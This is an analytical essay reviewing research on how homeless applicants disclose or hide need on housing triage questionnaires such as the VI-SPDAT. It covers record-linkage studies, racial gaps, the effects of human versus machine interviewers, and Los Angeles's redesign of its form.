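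Groups also differ in their disclosure norms, the shared expectations about what people may tell to whom. A man might talk freely about his depression to his brother or his pastor and still think it wrong to discuss it with an official. Reassuring him about stigma would not address that, but he might answer fully if someone else asked. In 2022 interviews with 35 people who help run homelessness systems in 28 US communities, one manager said that a Black man who heads a household would see answering questions about his health as a weakness. Another doubted that Black women would tell a case manager they had just met that they had exchanged sex for money. Most of the 35 were white, and these were impressions of other people's norms, so they are better treated as possible explanations than as evidence.

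If a hospital has turned someone away or a caseworker has reported them, they will see a larger p and probably a smaller g. Research reviewed by Cheng and colleagues found that what clients disclose depends on how much they trust the caseworker and how private they are, and that their scores also depend on how well the interviewer prompts them. The Bristol patients who wrote very little on their online forms were also judging how far to trust readers they did not know. Some people may find it easier to disclose need to a machine than to a person.

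### Hiding, forgetting and misunderstanding

People sometimes leave things out because they forget or misread the question. Others have never had a diagnosis, so they can truthfully deny a history of mental illness while being very ill. An interviewer can't tell from a "no" alone whether someone is hiding something or answering for one of these reasons.

Researchers can sometimes tell these causes apart by looking at which events people leave out. Forgetting should be most common for events that are minor, frequent or long past, whether or not they are embarrassing. Misunderstanding should be most common on ambiguous questions. Concealment should be most common for whatever carries the most stigma, even if it is recent and memorable.

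The best test of self-reports among homeless people comes from Vancouver. In *Accuracy of reported service use in a cohort of people*, Somers, Moniruzzaman and colleagues (2016) compared the answers of 433 chronically homeless, seriously mentally ill participants with provincial health, justice and welfare records. Interviewers used calendars to aid recall, and participants received 25 dollars for the main interview. The researchers predicted that people would under-report jail and emergency visits because both are embarrassing.

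| Event | Period | Answer and record agree | Reported, but no record | On record, but not reported | Share of those with a record who did not report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jail | 6 months | 87% | 4% | 9% | 45% |
| Emergency room visit | 6 months | 73% | 9% | 18% | 28% |
| Any hospital stay | 6 months | 73% | 16% | 11% | 28% |
| Two or more psychiatric stays | 5 years | 75% | 19% | 6% | 17% |
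| Over six months in hospital for mental illness | 5 years | 88% | 8% | 4% | About two-thirds |
| Welfare or disability payments | 1 month | 91% | 8% | 1% | 1% |

The last column is approximate because it is calculated from rounded published percentages. Somers and colleagues conclude that participants reported their histories accurately, which is reasonable if the aim is to estimate how much a group uses public services. But although agreement on jail was 87%, most of that came from people who had not been to jail and said so. Of every 100 participants, 20 had a record of jail in the last six months, and 9 of those 20 did not mention it.

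People are unlikely to forget a spell in jail within six months, particularly with a calendar in front of them, so concealment is the most likely explanation. Emergency visits are less clear because people may misunderstand the question. Somers and colleagues point out that homeless people often use emergency departments for ordinary medical care and may not count those visits as emergencies. Records can also be wrong, such as when someone gives a false name.

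Participants over-reported psychiatric stays. Memory errors could explain this, since people can easily place a dramatic stay from six or seven years ago within the last five. But trials like the one they were joining used self-reported psychiatric stays as an entry criterion and offered housing to some participants, so a few people may have over-reported deliberately to get in.

Over-reporting an event can understate need. Eight per cent of participants said they had received welfare or disability payments that did not appear in the records. In another study that Somers and colleagues cite, covering 7,220 homeless people with mental disorders, 41% of those who reported receiving social security benefits had no matching record. On the VI-SPDAT, having no income earns a point, so people who wrongly report an income lower their own score. People who leave out an emergency visit or a night in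 jail can likewise miss the emergency-services point. In Vancouver, the errors on welfare, jail and emergency visits would all have tended to make people look less needy.

Hwang, Chambers and Katic (2015), in *Accuracy of Self-Reported Health Care Use in a Population-Based Sample*, made a similar comparison in Toronto. They recruited 1,163 homeless adults from shelters and meal programmes in 2004 and 2005, asked about their health care use over the previous 12 months, and checked the answers against health records. Of the people with a recorded emergency visit, 80% reported having had one. The figure was 73% for overnight hospital stays and 89% for outpatient visits. Among people with no record of the type of care in question, 17% reported an emergency visit, 9% a hospital stay and 63% an outpatient visit.

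On average, homeless adults in Toronto reported 0.6 fewer emergency visits and 1.6 more outpatient visits than their records showed. The average difference for hospital stays was zero because omissions and additions cancelled out, as in the invented housing queue, but more than a quarter of those with a recorded stay had reported none. Hwang and colleagues call homeless adults quite accurate reporters, especially of emergency visits and hospital stays. That is fair for a health survey, but a triage office relying on these answers would have missed about one emergency patient in five.

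Both studies used research interviews, so their error rates may not apply to a housing office, where people have more to gain and more to fear. But they show that large omissions occur even when the interviewer is careful and little depends on the answer.

### Differences between groups

If some groups have more reason than others to hide their need, they will report less than they have, and help will go to other people even when the form looks fair. Several studies have found gaps between groups in what people report, though most could not establish whether differences in disclosure caused them.

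Between 2016 and 2020, a nurse asked 7,884 people entering the Middlesex Jail & House of Correction in Billerica, Massachusetts, "Do you have a history of mental illness?" Of these, 57% said yes. Researchers compared groups by odds, meaning the number who said yes divided by the number who said no, and adjusted for age and for whether people were born abroad. Black people's odds of saying yes were 0.56 times those of white people. The ratio was 0.75 for Hispanic people and 0.47 for Asian people and Pacific Islanders. If, for example, 60% of white people said yes, their odds would be 1.5. The odds for Black people would then be 0.84, which means about 46% would say yes.

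Some denials were doubtful, since 222 of the roughly 3,400 people who denied any history of mental illness reported taking psychiatric medication. Some may have been hiding an illness, while others may not have considered a prescription for sleep or anxiety to be psychiatric treatment. The researchers suggest that people may fear isolation if they admit to mental illness, and that Black people may be less willing to confide in a health system that has mistreated them. But less access to doctors would produce the same gap, because people who have never seen a psychiatrist have no diagnosis to report. Among those who did report a history, Black people had about half the odds of white people of reporting medication. Since the nurses' lists had been checked with pharmacies, that difference looks more like unequal treatment than unequal honesty. The study also counted anyone who reported an illness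 at any intake as having a history, so it could not measure how often the 47% of people who entered the jail more than once denied an illness at one visit and admitted it at the next.

VI-SPDAT scores also differ by race. Wilkey and colleagues analysed assessments from 2014 to 2018 in the areas around Portland, Seattle and Roanoke. Among single adults, people of colour had 0.76 times the odds of white people of scoring 8 or more, the top band. Wilkey and colleagues mistakenly describe them as 32% less likely to reach it, and Petry and colleagues repeat that figure. The 32% is actually how much higher white people's odds were. About 35% of white single adults and 31% of single adults of colour scored 8 or more, which is a real gap but much smaller than the reported one. Among families, the researchers found no clear difference in the combined data.

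The gap also varied by question. White single adults were more likely to earn the point on eight of the sixteen sections, including those on substance use, mental health and medication. People of colour were more likely to earn it on three, which covered sleeping outdoors, having no planned activities and being unable to manage basic needs. The sections where white people were ahead generally cover more private information, which would fit a difference in disclosure, but would also fit a form built around problems more common among white homeless people. Wilkey and colleagues favour the second explanation, or at least think the tool contributes to the gap, noting that it was partly based on research on a mostly white, male and chronically homeless population.

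*Invisible intersectionality in measuring vulnerability among individuals experiencing homelessness* (Cronley, 2020) found that white women had higher VI-SPDAT scores than Black women and than men of either race. Cronley had expected Black women to score highest, given the trauma that women face without shelter and the high rate of homelessness among Black people. Yet Black and white women were similarly likely to say that trauma or abuse had made them homeless. If Black women were simply less willing to talk to interviewers, they should have been less likely to say yes to such a sensitive question.

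Rehn (2026, *Chronically Inaccurate*) analysed 57,767 records from Utah's homelessness database, covering the VI-SPDAT, the full SPDAT and their family versions. People of colour, men, older adults and veterans got lower scores than white people, women, younger adults and non-veterans. Rehn used differential item functioning, which tests whether people who are alike overall answer a particular question differently depending on their group. Researchers usually treat people as alike if they have the same total score, so the method is good at finding a single badly worded question but poor at finding people who hold back throughout. Those people's totals are too low, so they are compared with people who need less help than they do.

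### Telling less or needing less

Two groups of 100 people apply for help, and 40 people in each group are in need. Of those in need, 80% disclose it in group A and 50% in group B. An office has 26 places and draws lots among everyone who discloses. With 32 claimants from group A and 20 from group B, each claimant has a 50% chance of a place, so on average 16 places go to group A and 10 to group B.

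The office, however, sees only the claimants, so it would see the same numbers if group B were as open as group A but had only 25 people in need.

| | Group A | Group B, less open | Group B, less need |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in need | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Share of them who disclose | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Claimants | 32 | 20 | 20 |
| Places, on average | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a place for a person in need | 40% | 25% | 40% |

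The lottery is unfair to group B if its members are less open about their need, but the same 16 and 10 are exactly fair if they have less need. Checking how staff treated the claimants would not show which is true, because every claimant had the same chance in both cases.

In Allegheny County before 2020, Black and white applicants with the same VI-SPDAT score were equally likely to get a place in a housing programme. But Black applicants scored lower on average (7.5, against 8.4 for white applicants), and a smaller share of them got a place (14.5%, against 17.6%). Whether that was unfair depends on whether the lower scores reflected less need.

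Linked records are one way to tell whether a group reports less need because it has less or because it is less open. A researcher starts with people whose need is already known from another source and counts how many of them disclose it. In the example, 32 of 40 would disclose in group A. In group B, it would be 20 of 40 if the group is less open, but 20 of 25 if it has less need. *Racial and gender bias in self-reported needs* (Kithulgoda, Vaithianathan and Parsell, 2024) used this method to check answers to a homelessness triage questionnaire about psychiatric care, emergency care and incarceration. Black women were more likely than non-Black men of the same age to under-report psychiatric hospital stays and incarceration. Black clients as a whole were also significantly more likely to under-report psychiatric stays. Under-reporting of emergency visits and mental health crisis services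 was not significantly linked to race, or to race and gender combined.

Poor memory is unlikely to explain this pattern, since people should not forget a psychiatric admission more readily than an emergency visit. The gap also appeared for only some kinds of event, which suggests that Black clients are not guarded about everything. The comparison between Black women and other men mixes the effects of race and gender, so it can't show how much each contributed. Kithulgoda and Vaithianathan also wrote the technical report on the tool that replaced the VI-SPDAT in Allegheny County. That tool scores people from records, so they had some stake in showing that self-reports are unreliable.

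Cheng and colleagues used records to estimate need directly. They retrospectively applied the new tool to people who had taken the VI-SPDAT, scoring each person from 1 to 10 on their risk of jail, psychiatric hospital stays and frequent emergency visits over the following year. Black applicants averaged 6.5 and white applicants 6.3, whereas white applicants had averaged almost a point higher on the VI-SPDAT. This is the strongest evidence here that Black applicants' lower VI-SPDAT scores did not reflect lower need.

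This doesn't prove that they disclosed less. The two scores measure rather different things, and their correlation across individuals is only 0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The VI-SPDAT also gives points for abuse, debts and broken relationships, which county databases mostly don't record, so some of the gap could come from the questions rather than the answers. The records are also an imperfect measure of need, because how often people go to jail depends partly on policing, and some people never appear in the records.

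Researchers can also check for understated need by looking at what happens to clients later. If Black clients hid more need than white clients, they should do worse afterwards than white clients who gave identical answers. Petry and colleagues followed 11,036 people who had left homelessness and compared those with similar answers and similar housing. Black clients had the same odds as white clients of becoming homeless again within a year (the odds ratio was 1.00, and the data were compatible with ratios from 0.91 to 1.10). Native American and Alaska Native clients had 1.7 times the odds, which could mean that their answers understated their need or that the housing suited them less well. That estimate is rough because there were only 117 of them.

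Petry and colleagues' result is the best argument against a general reporting gap between Black and white clients, but their sample weakens it. About two-thirds of the people they followed had gone into supportive housing, and nearly all of those had scored 8 or more, so someone like Ana, who said too little to reach the top band, was much less likely to be among them. Rehn included people whom no programme had housed, half of whom were back in a shelter within 28 days, and found that people of colour had one of the highest rates of return. The evidence of hidden need is therefore stronger among people who were not housed than among those who were, as one would expect. Rehn's result does not prove concealment either, because people of colour may return to shelters more often for other reasons, such as discrimination by landlords.

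### The same case, rated by everyone

Groups can also differ in how they use the words and numbers on a form. Suppose interviewers ask how much pain limits daily life, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely). Fatima answers 2 and George answers 3. George may be in more pain, or Fatima may come from a family where people call pain severe only when it is unbearable. Survey researchers call such habits response styles. They include choosing the ends of a scale, staying near the middle, and agreeing with whatever the interviewer says.

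Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of an invented person that every respondent rates on the same scale. The interviewer might describe Maria, who has to stop and rest after walking 200 metres and takes painkillers every day. Fatima rates Maria's pain at 1 and her own at 2, while George rates Maria's at 2 and his own at 3. Both put themselves one step above Maria, so their own ratings differ because they use the scale differently, not because their pain differs. If George had also rated Maria at 1, he would have put himself two steps above her, and the difference between his pain and Fatima's would have been real.

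A researcher can avoid assuming that the steps are equal by recording only whether each respondent rates themselves below, level with or above Maria. Adding vignettes of milder and more severe cases allows finer distinctions. Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues introduced the method in 2004, using questions on political influence. People in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did, but they also gave higher ratings to the people in the vignettes. Correcting for this reversed the order of the two countries.

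The method assumes that respondents understand Maria's situation in the same way and judge themselves by the standard they apply to her. The second assumption fails whenever someone hides their own need. If Fatima privately thinks her pain is worse than Maria's but is ashamed to say so, she will rate Maria's pain honestly and understate her own, and the vignette will make her look healthier than she is. Researchers trying to explain a gap between groups would therefore need both vignettes, which correct for differences in how people use the scale, and linked records, which can detect concealment.

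Vignettes also matter less for questions that leave little room for interpretation, such as whether someone has been to jail, than for questions that leave a lot, such as whether they can take care of their basic needs. And vignettes would be a poor addition to a form that decides who gets a home, because an applicant who worked out their purpose could rate Maria as nearly well and so appear worse off by comparison, without changing any answers about themselves.

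### Whether to adjust scores by group

If an office knew that group B disclosed less, it could reserve 13 of the 26 places for each group, so that a person in need would have the same chance in both, about 33%. Leaving the scores alone would mean knowingly accepting a chance of 40% for one group and 25% for the other. Treating every answer alike only looks neutral when one group's answers miss more of its need. This is a serious argument, and people who object to any adjustment on principle need to answer it.

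The adjustment would give the extra places to the 20 people in group B who disclosed, raising their chance from 50% to 65%. In group A, the chance for those who disclosed would fall from 50% to 41%. The 20 people in group B who kept quiet are the ones the original lottery wronged, and they would still get nothing.

Adjusting points instead of places runs into the same difficulty, because a group's average understatement may not match any individual's. Suppose members of a group understate their need by one point on average. Four of them have a true score of 8, but two report 8 and two report 6. Adding a point to everyone in the group gives scores of 9, 9, 7 and 7. The average is now correct, but all four scores are wrong. The two who reported their full need had already reached the band for supportive housing, and they now rank above people from other groups with the same need. The two who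 understated theirs are still below the band.

Giving everyone in a group an extra point would help some people just below the line. Every scoring rule makes mistakes about individuals, but this correction would be easier to defend if its proper size were known. In Wilkey and colleagues' data, the odds of a high score for people of colour were 0.84 times those for white people around Portland and 0.53 times around Roanoke, and there was no clear gap for families overall. Kithulgoda and colleagues found a gap for psychiatric stays but not for emergency visits. A correction worked out in one county could easily be too large in the next, or could reward a group that was telling the truth. If group B had less need, giving it 13 places would raise its chance to 52% and cut group A's to about 33%.

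Groups with lower scores do not always get fewer homes. In Los Angeles, Black people had lower scores but were slightly overrepresented in the homelessness agency's permanent housing programmes, according to a 2018 report described in The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing Gives Black and Latino People Experiencing Homelessness Lower Priority Scores* (2023). Latino people were slightly underrepresented. The agency's data may count people who found a home on their own as permanently housed, so the comparison is loose, but it is another reason to measure what happens to applicants before correcting their scores.

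A bonus point for race would also be an obvious target for legal challenge in the United States. Wilkey and colleagues quote 2017 HUD guidance that bars local services from using any assessment tool or prioritisation process that would discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. They argue that a tool which scores people of colour too low already breaks federal rules, so keeping such a tool may not be legally safe either.

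Many agencies have tried to change the questions instead. Los Angeles ran a research project from 2020 to 2023 to reduce bias in its triage tools, described in CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023). Some of the managers interviewed in 2022 said that their communities had added questions about being refused housing or work because of a criminal or credit record. This avoids giving points for race itself, and it makes sense if the old form measured the wrong problems, but it does much less for someone who hides problems the form already asks about. To address that, one community let mental health providers bring in case notes that could correct a person's score without changing anyone else's.

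Group differences may be more useful for deciding whom to talk to again. In the example, 68 people in group A report no need, and 8 of them (12%) are hiding one. In group B, 80 people report no need, and 20 of them (25%) are hiding one. A "no" from group B is therefore about twice as likely to be false, although three-quarters of group B's "no" answers are true.

Suppose the office has time to speak again with 40 of the people who said no. If it picks them at random, about 8 will be hiding a need. If it picks only from group B, 10 will be. Finding those two extra people means questioning 30 others twice because of their group, which may deepen the distrust that kept some people quiet. It also means ignoring the 8 people in group A who are hiding a need. What a shelter worker has noticed, such as Ana flinching when a certain man walks past, is a much better guide to whom to ask again.

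## How the way of asking changes the answer

A shelter worker who asks Ana again could also change how she asks, by closing the office door, handing Ana a tablet, or playing recorded questions. Survey researchers call the channel used to ask a question the interview mode. They have compared modes for decades because the same person often gives different answers in different modes.

Changing the mode of asking mostly affects two of the terms that decided whether Ana would reveal a need. The burden of answering, s, falls if nobody is watching her face. Her estimate of p, the chance that her answer will reach someone who will use it against her, depends on who she thinks will read it.

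### Who hears the answer

| Interview mode | A person hears each answer as Ana gives it | Bystanders can overhear | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Telephone | Yes | Ana's side only | Yes |
| Paper form | No | No | No |
| Recorded voice in headphones, answers by key | No | No | Only those programmed in advance |
| AI interviewer, spoken | No | At least Ana's side | Yes |
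| AI interviewer, typed | No | No | Yes |

Housing office staff can read the answers afterwards in all of these modes, so answering privately only means that no one hears the person answer.

Even so, people answer differently when an interviewer is present. Some hold back embarrassing facts and others exaggerate admirable ones, and Lange (2013) notes that both tendencies are weaker when people fill in the answers themselves. Bystanders also affect what people disclose. A case manager with a private office told CESTTRR, the team that redesigned the Los Angeles questionnaire, that clients shared more there than with colleagues who worked in open cubicles.

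*The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability* (2007), on surveys of racial attitudes, argues that a listener distorts people's answers only when they want approval, lack privacy, and have a clear idea of which answer looks good. A tablet would give Ana privacy, which should help if she denies drinking because she wants the worker to think well of her, but won't help if she denies it because she thinks drinkers don't get homes.

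### Answers checked against records

Survey researchers have tested the effect of a listener on its own by having an interviewer read the question aloud and the respondent write the answer on a separate sheet and seal it in an envelope. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) describe how people answered more honestly this way than when they had to speak, although the interviewer was still in the room and they knew someone would eventually open the envelope.

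Recorded questions let people who read poorly answer in private too. In an audio self-interview, a computer plays each question through headphones and the respondent presses a key to answer. In *Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence*, Turner, Ku and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned 1,690 young men in a US survey to an audio self-interview or a paper form. Reports of sex with other men and of injecting drugs were at least three times as common in the audio version, even though the paper form was also private.

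When a behaviour is rare, a rise in admissions can come mostly from mistakes. Researchers usually read it as a gain in honesty, which is reasonable because few people would invent an admission that shames them. But suppose 20 of 1,000 people inject drugs. Face to face, half of them admit it and nobody else says yes, so the interviewers count 10. When a recorded voice asks and people answer by pressing a key, 16 of the 20 admit it, but 2% of the other 980 press the wrong key, which adds about 20 false admissions. The count rises to about 36. Six more drug users have told the truth, but the estimate is now nearly double the real number, and more than half of those who said yes do not inject. In a survey, these errors would distort a percentage, but in a triage office they would give about 20 people points for a problem they do not have.

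Researchers need records to know whether extra admissions are true or mistaken. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked recent university graduates about their academic performance, including both flattering and embarrassing details, and checked the answers against the university's files. Graduates were randomly assigned to speak to a telephone interviewer, answer an automated voice on the telephone, or fill in a web form. Those who used the web form admitted more than those who spoke to an interviewer, and their answers were more accurate. The results for the automated voice fell in between.

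A private mode can lose people, however. *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection*, a second analysis of an alumni survey with the same three modes, found that some graduates dropped out when the interviewer transferred them to the automated voice or the web, and that for some questions these losses cancelled out the gain in accuracy. For example, if 95 of 100 people in need finish an interview and 60% of them disclose, the interviewer learns of 57. If 75 finish a web form and 75% of them disclose, the form identifies about 56. A survey can partly correct for the missing 25 with weights, but a housing office can't use weights to find the people who didn't finish the form.

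Failing grades are also less sensitive than what people are asked to disclose in a housing interview. The comparison is still the best guide to mode effects here, because the researchers knew the true answers and randomly assigned how each person was asked.

### Talking to a machine

The recorded voice and the web form are private, but they do not react, and people tend to tell more to someone who seems interested. Gratch and colleagues wanted to see whether an animated interviewer could offer both privacy and warmth. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist to talk to SimSensei, a character on a screen who asks about sleep and other symptoms, nods, and says she is sorry when she hears bad news.

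The researchers told some participants that software was running the conversation. They told the others that the character was like a puppet, worked by a colleague in another room who could see and hear them. A hidden operator ran some of the interviews in both groups, so the researchers could separate the effect of what people believed from the effect of what was happening. After they dropped failed sessions and participants who had not believed the story, 154 people remained.

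Participants who thought they were talking to software reported less fear of being judged (16.5 points against 18.6) and did less to manage the impression they made (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a person was really at the controls made no difference to either measure. One participant who thought a person was at the controls complained that "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there". The paper reports a gap in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4, a modest effect.

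The scales measured how people felt, and Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of disclosure. But in a journal article also published in 2014, the same group found that people who believed they were talking to software revealed more personal details. USC Today, the university's news site, reported that these people had been more honest about their symptoms, which goes beyond the evidence because nobody compared their answers with medical records.

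Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, then tried the same kind of interviewer with soldiers. US service members returning from deployment fill in an official health form that goes into their military record, and they may fear losing a posting or a security clearance if they admit to trauma. The researchers asked 29 members of the Colorado National Guard, back from a year in Afghanistan, for access to their official answers. The soldiers also answered the form's three questions about post-traumatic stress on an anonymised computer version and then in conversation with the virtual interviewer. The 24 soldiers with complete data reported an average of 0.25 symptoms out of three on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymised one and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer, or about 6, 8 and 19 yeses in total out of a possible 72.

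The questions differed, though. The official form asks about an experience so frightening, horrible or upsetting that it caused symptoms in the past month. The virtual interviewer asked soldiers about any recent times they had felt jumpy, which is a lower bar. In a second study of 126 serving soldiers and veterans, the researchers also used the interviewer's wording on the anonymised form, and the gap shrank to 1.21 symptoms against 1.05, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The gap was clear only among the half with milder symptoms on a separate checklist (0.53 against 0.17). Everyone also completed the form before the interview, which gave them time to think about the questions.

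Serving soldiers reported far fewer symptoms than veterans, 0.16 compared with 1.27, and the virtual interviewer did not detectably narrow that gap. The soldiers may have been healthier, but they also had careers to protect. If that concern kept them from reporting symptoms, the virtual interviewer did not overcome it.

### Writing for a machine

Describing a symptom well takes more effort than ticking a box for "yes", and people seem to make less of that effort for a machine. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment led by the psychologists Moritz Reis and Wilfried Kunde. They asked 500 people to write symptom reports for unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms, two common complaints, and led them to believe that either a chatbot or a doctor would read the reports. The reports for the chatbot were less suitable for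 judging how urgent the case was and about a tenth shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6. Quality was lower even among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

A gap of 27 characters can matter: "worse when I lie down" takes only 21, and doctors treat a headache that gets worse lying down as a possible warning sign. The researchers think people expect a machine to match them to a standard pattern and miss what is particular to their case. Doubts about the machine's ability and worries about privacy may also contribute. The experiment does not show which reason matters most.

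Earlier work makes the first explanation plausible. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants read medical advice that differed only in whether the label said a person, an AI or both had written it. They judged the advice less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI. People have less reason to write much if they expect the reader to understand little.

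So people hide less from a machine but also explain less to it, for different reasons. Shame makes it hard to admit to drinking, and a machine reduces that shame. Describing a headache isn't shameful, but it takes thought, and people seem to put in less thought if they doubt that the reader will use the description. On a screen, Ana might well answer yes when asked whether a partner has hit her, then type only "headaches" in the next box, leaving out that they began after he pushed her into a wall.

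The experiments also differed in how much the system interacted with people, which may matter as much. SimSensei responded and asked follow-up questions, whereas the Würzburg participants wrote a single report and got no reply. The Würzburg researchers suggest that developers show people examples of a good description and have the AI ask for missing details, as the chat on the medical website Symptomate did. Neither remedy is certain to work. Staff in Swedish clinics told Steerling and colleagues that some patients do not properly answer automated questions they find irrelevant, and both staff and patients said that patients often don't know what a professional needs to hear. One professional thought it easier to explain "the stomach hurting compared to the mind hurting".

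Human interviewers also get incomplete answers. According to *Electronic Symptom Reporting Between Patient and Provider*, a review of trials, doctors draw out only about half of the information considered important in a consultation, and people generally report more symptoms, and more serious ones, by computer than face to face or by telephone. Taken together, separate experiments suggest using a machine that asks closed questions about shameful matters and presses for detail on everything else. A proper test of this design would vary who respondents think will read their answers, the sensitivity of the complaint and the chance of follow-up questions in the same experiment.

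### Freer answers and truer ones

Almost all of this research comes from settings where respondents gain nothing by exaggerating. People in a housing queue can gain by it, so more disclosure from them may not mean more truth. If a machine makes people less embarrassed to admit a need, it may also make them less embarrassed to invent one.

In the earlier example, an applicant gained by lying if their discomfort at lying, m, was below 43 units. Someone who would feel 60 units of discomfort at lying to a caseworker's face stays honest. If lying to a screen feels half as bad, their discomfort falls to 30 units and they gain by lying.

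*Honesty in the Digital Age* (Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, 2022) reports two experiments in which 866 people could earn more by giving a false report. They cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine as with a person, and giving the machine human features did not reduce the cheating. In the second experiment, dishonest participants also preferred the machine when they had a choice. The stakes were small and nobody was competing for a home, but the result is hard to dismiss. A tablet that helps Ana report her full 11 points might also make it easier for Dev to add a few to his 10.

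Job interviews are more like triage, because the answers decide who gets something scarce. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. Transcripts showed that the AI drew out more information relevant to the hiring decision. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI.

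The retention figure suggests that the extra information was useful, because if the AI had merely encouraged applicants to boast, firms would probably have hired worse people and lost them sooner. But job applicants who overstate their abilities soon have to do the work, whereas living in a home doesn't reveal that a housing applicant overstated their need.

Applicants also adjust their answers to how they think a machine will score them. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found that people who believed an AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less emotional than people who expected a human assessor. In a housing interview, the same belief might lead someone to list hospital visits but not mention being afraid. This can change the ranking even if no one lies, and it would penalise people whose needs are mostly ones they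 think a machine ignores.

Saying more can also hurt the person answering. One SimSensei participant said "I shared a lot of personal things" and explained that a human being would have judged them. Such sharing is harmless in a study that protects its recordings, but in an agency's database, a later reader, a court or a hacker could find every extra detail. For an item that earns no points, g is zero, so the applicant takes the risk and gains nothing. An agency that uses a conversational machine should therefore stop it from asking about anything the agency does not intend to use. It should also tell applicants early on which staff will read the conversation, even though some would then say less.

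The effect of having a machine ask the questions may also fade with use. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which people who talked to a virtual character repeatedly became more concerned with making a good impression, while people who used a plain text system became less concerned. Users may gradually come to see a character that smiles and remembers things as someone to impress.

### What an agency can promise

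If fear keeps someone quiet, the obvious remedy is a promise about what will happen to the answer. Surveys often promise anonymity, meaning that nobody can connect an answer to a person. A promise of confidentiality is weaker, because staff know whose answer it is but agree not to pass it on.

Anonymity seems to make a large difference when people have a career to protect. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Warner and others in which soldiers who filled in the post-deployment checklist anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as appeared on the official forms. However, only 1,712 of 3,502 soldiers chose to fill in the anonymous version, and those with symptoms to report may have been more likely to do so. The Colorado soldiers, who completed both versions, gave about 8 yeses anonymously and 6 officially, but 24 people are too few to be conclusive.

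Experiments on promises of confidentiality have found smaller effects. Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995) reviewed them in *Confidentiality Assurances and Response* and concluded that such promises improved responses somewhat when the questions were sensitive and did little otherwise. In experiments reported in *Confidentiality Assurances in Surveys* (Singer, Hippler and Schwarz 1992), people who heard a more elaborate assurance expected more threatening questions and were less willing to take part, which suggests that even a truthful promise should be short.

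A triage office cannot make either promise in full. It has to know who Ana is, which rules out both anonymity and randomized response, a survey technique that uses chance to hide each person's true answer. It also has to act on what she says and often share it with whoever runs the housing. But it can promise to limit how it uses her answer, for example by using it to decide how urgently she needs a home and not giving it to the police unless a court orders it to.

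If such a promise led the mother who drinks to put her chance of losing her children at 2% instead of 5%, her expected loss would fall from 50 units to 20. She stood to gain 50 by speaking up, so she would do it unless the shame outweighed the remaining 30. But many US states require caseworkers to report children they believe are in danger. If the office promises that nothing will happen and a caseworker then has to report one mother, other parents will hear about it and may put the risk well above 5%. The office would do better to state the exception at the start, even though that will keep some parents quiet.

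Limits on how answers are used can also correct g, the applicant's belief about whether a true answer helps. A worker could tell Ana that a yes to the drinking question cannot count against her. That tells Dev less about the scoring than a list of points would. But if the reassurance appears only beside questions that earn points, an attentive applicant will notice.

### The Los Angeles redesign

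Los Angeles put several of these ideas into practice when it rebuilt its VI-SPDAT. CESTTRR began in 2020 by surveying 45 service providers. More than two-thirds said that the sensitivity of the questions was a serious obstacle, and just over half said the same of clients' trust. Interviews with staff and clients the next year showed that staff often used the form at the first meeting, before the client had any reason to trust them, and that one client had not realised it was an assessment.

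The same interviews also show a drawback of familiarity. One provider described discussions at the agency about "helping a client increase their housing score". The provider would tell the client a week or two ahead what the questions would cover, so that the client could prepare answers. Someone like Ana needs that help, but it would work equally well for Dev. An assessor who has known a client for months may also badly want that client to get a home.

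To rewrite the questions, CESTTRR recruited an advisory board of about 20 people, nearly three-quarters of whom had been homeless. A statistical model first cut the questions from 35, by CESTTRR's count, to 9. Advisers and officials thought 9 was too few and restored others, bringing the total to 19. Board members then reworded the questions they found unclear, stigmatising or likely to bring back trauma, voted on the alternatives, and tried out the chosen versions in role-plays.

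On the old form, people got a point if they had lost a place to stay because of drink or drugs. On the new one, they are asked whether they feel that "drinking or drugs may have created barriers to secure and maintain housing". Three questions, on coercion, drinking or drug use, and selling medication, include a statement that answering yes will not lead to punishment or negative consequences.

Under the new instructions, staff should also wait until they have built some rapport, find a private place where possible, check that the client isn't exhausted or hungry, and ask whether the client would prefer a different interviewer. They should offer a break after difficult questions. They should read the questions word for word until they know them well enough to make small adjustments.

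All of these changes seem humane, and most follow from the reasons people give for keeping quiet, but it is unclear whether they produce truer answers. The softer wording on drink and drugs lowers the threshold for answering yes, as the virtual interviewer's questions did for the soldiers, so more people may say yes without anyone being more honest. The statement about consequences is broader than a housing agency can guarantee, since the agency does not control the police or the courts.

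In the revised scoring, having spent more than 24 hours in custody in the past six months earns five points, more than any other answer, so anyone who hides it loses more points than they would have on the old form. In Vancouver, nearly half of the people with a recent jail record did not mention it. CESTTRR had recommended reassuring clients about questions on incarceration, but its scored list of questions does not include the reassurance beside this one.

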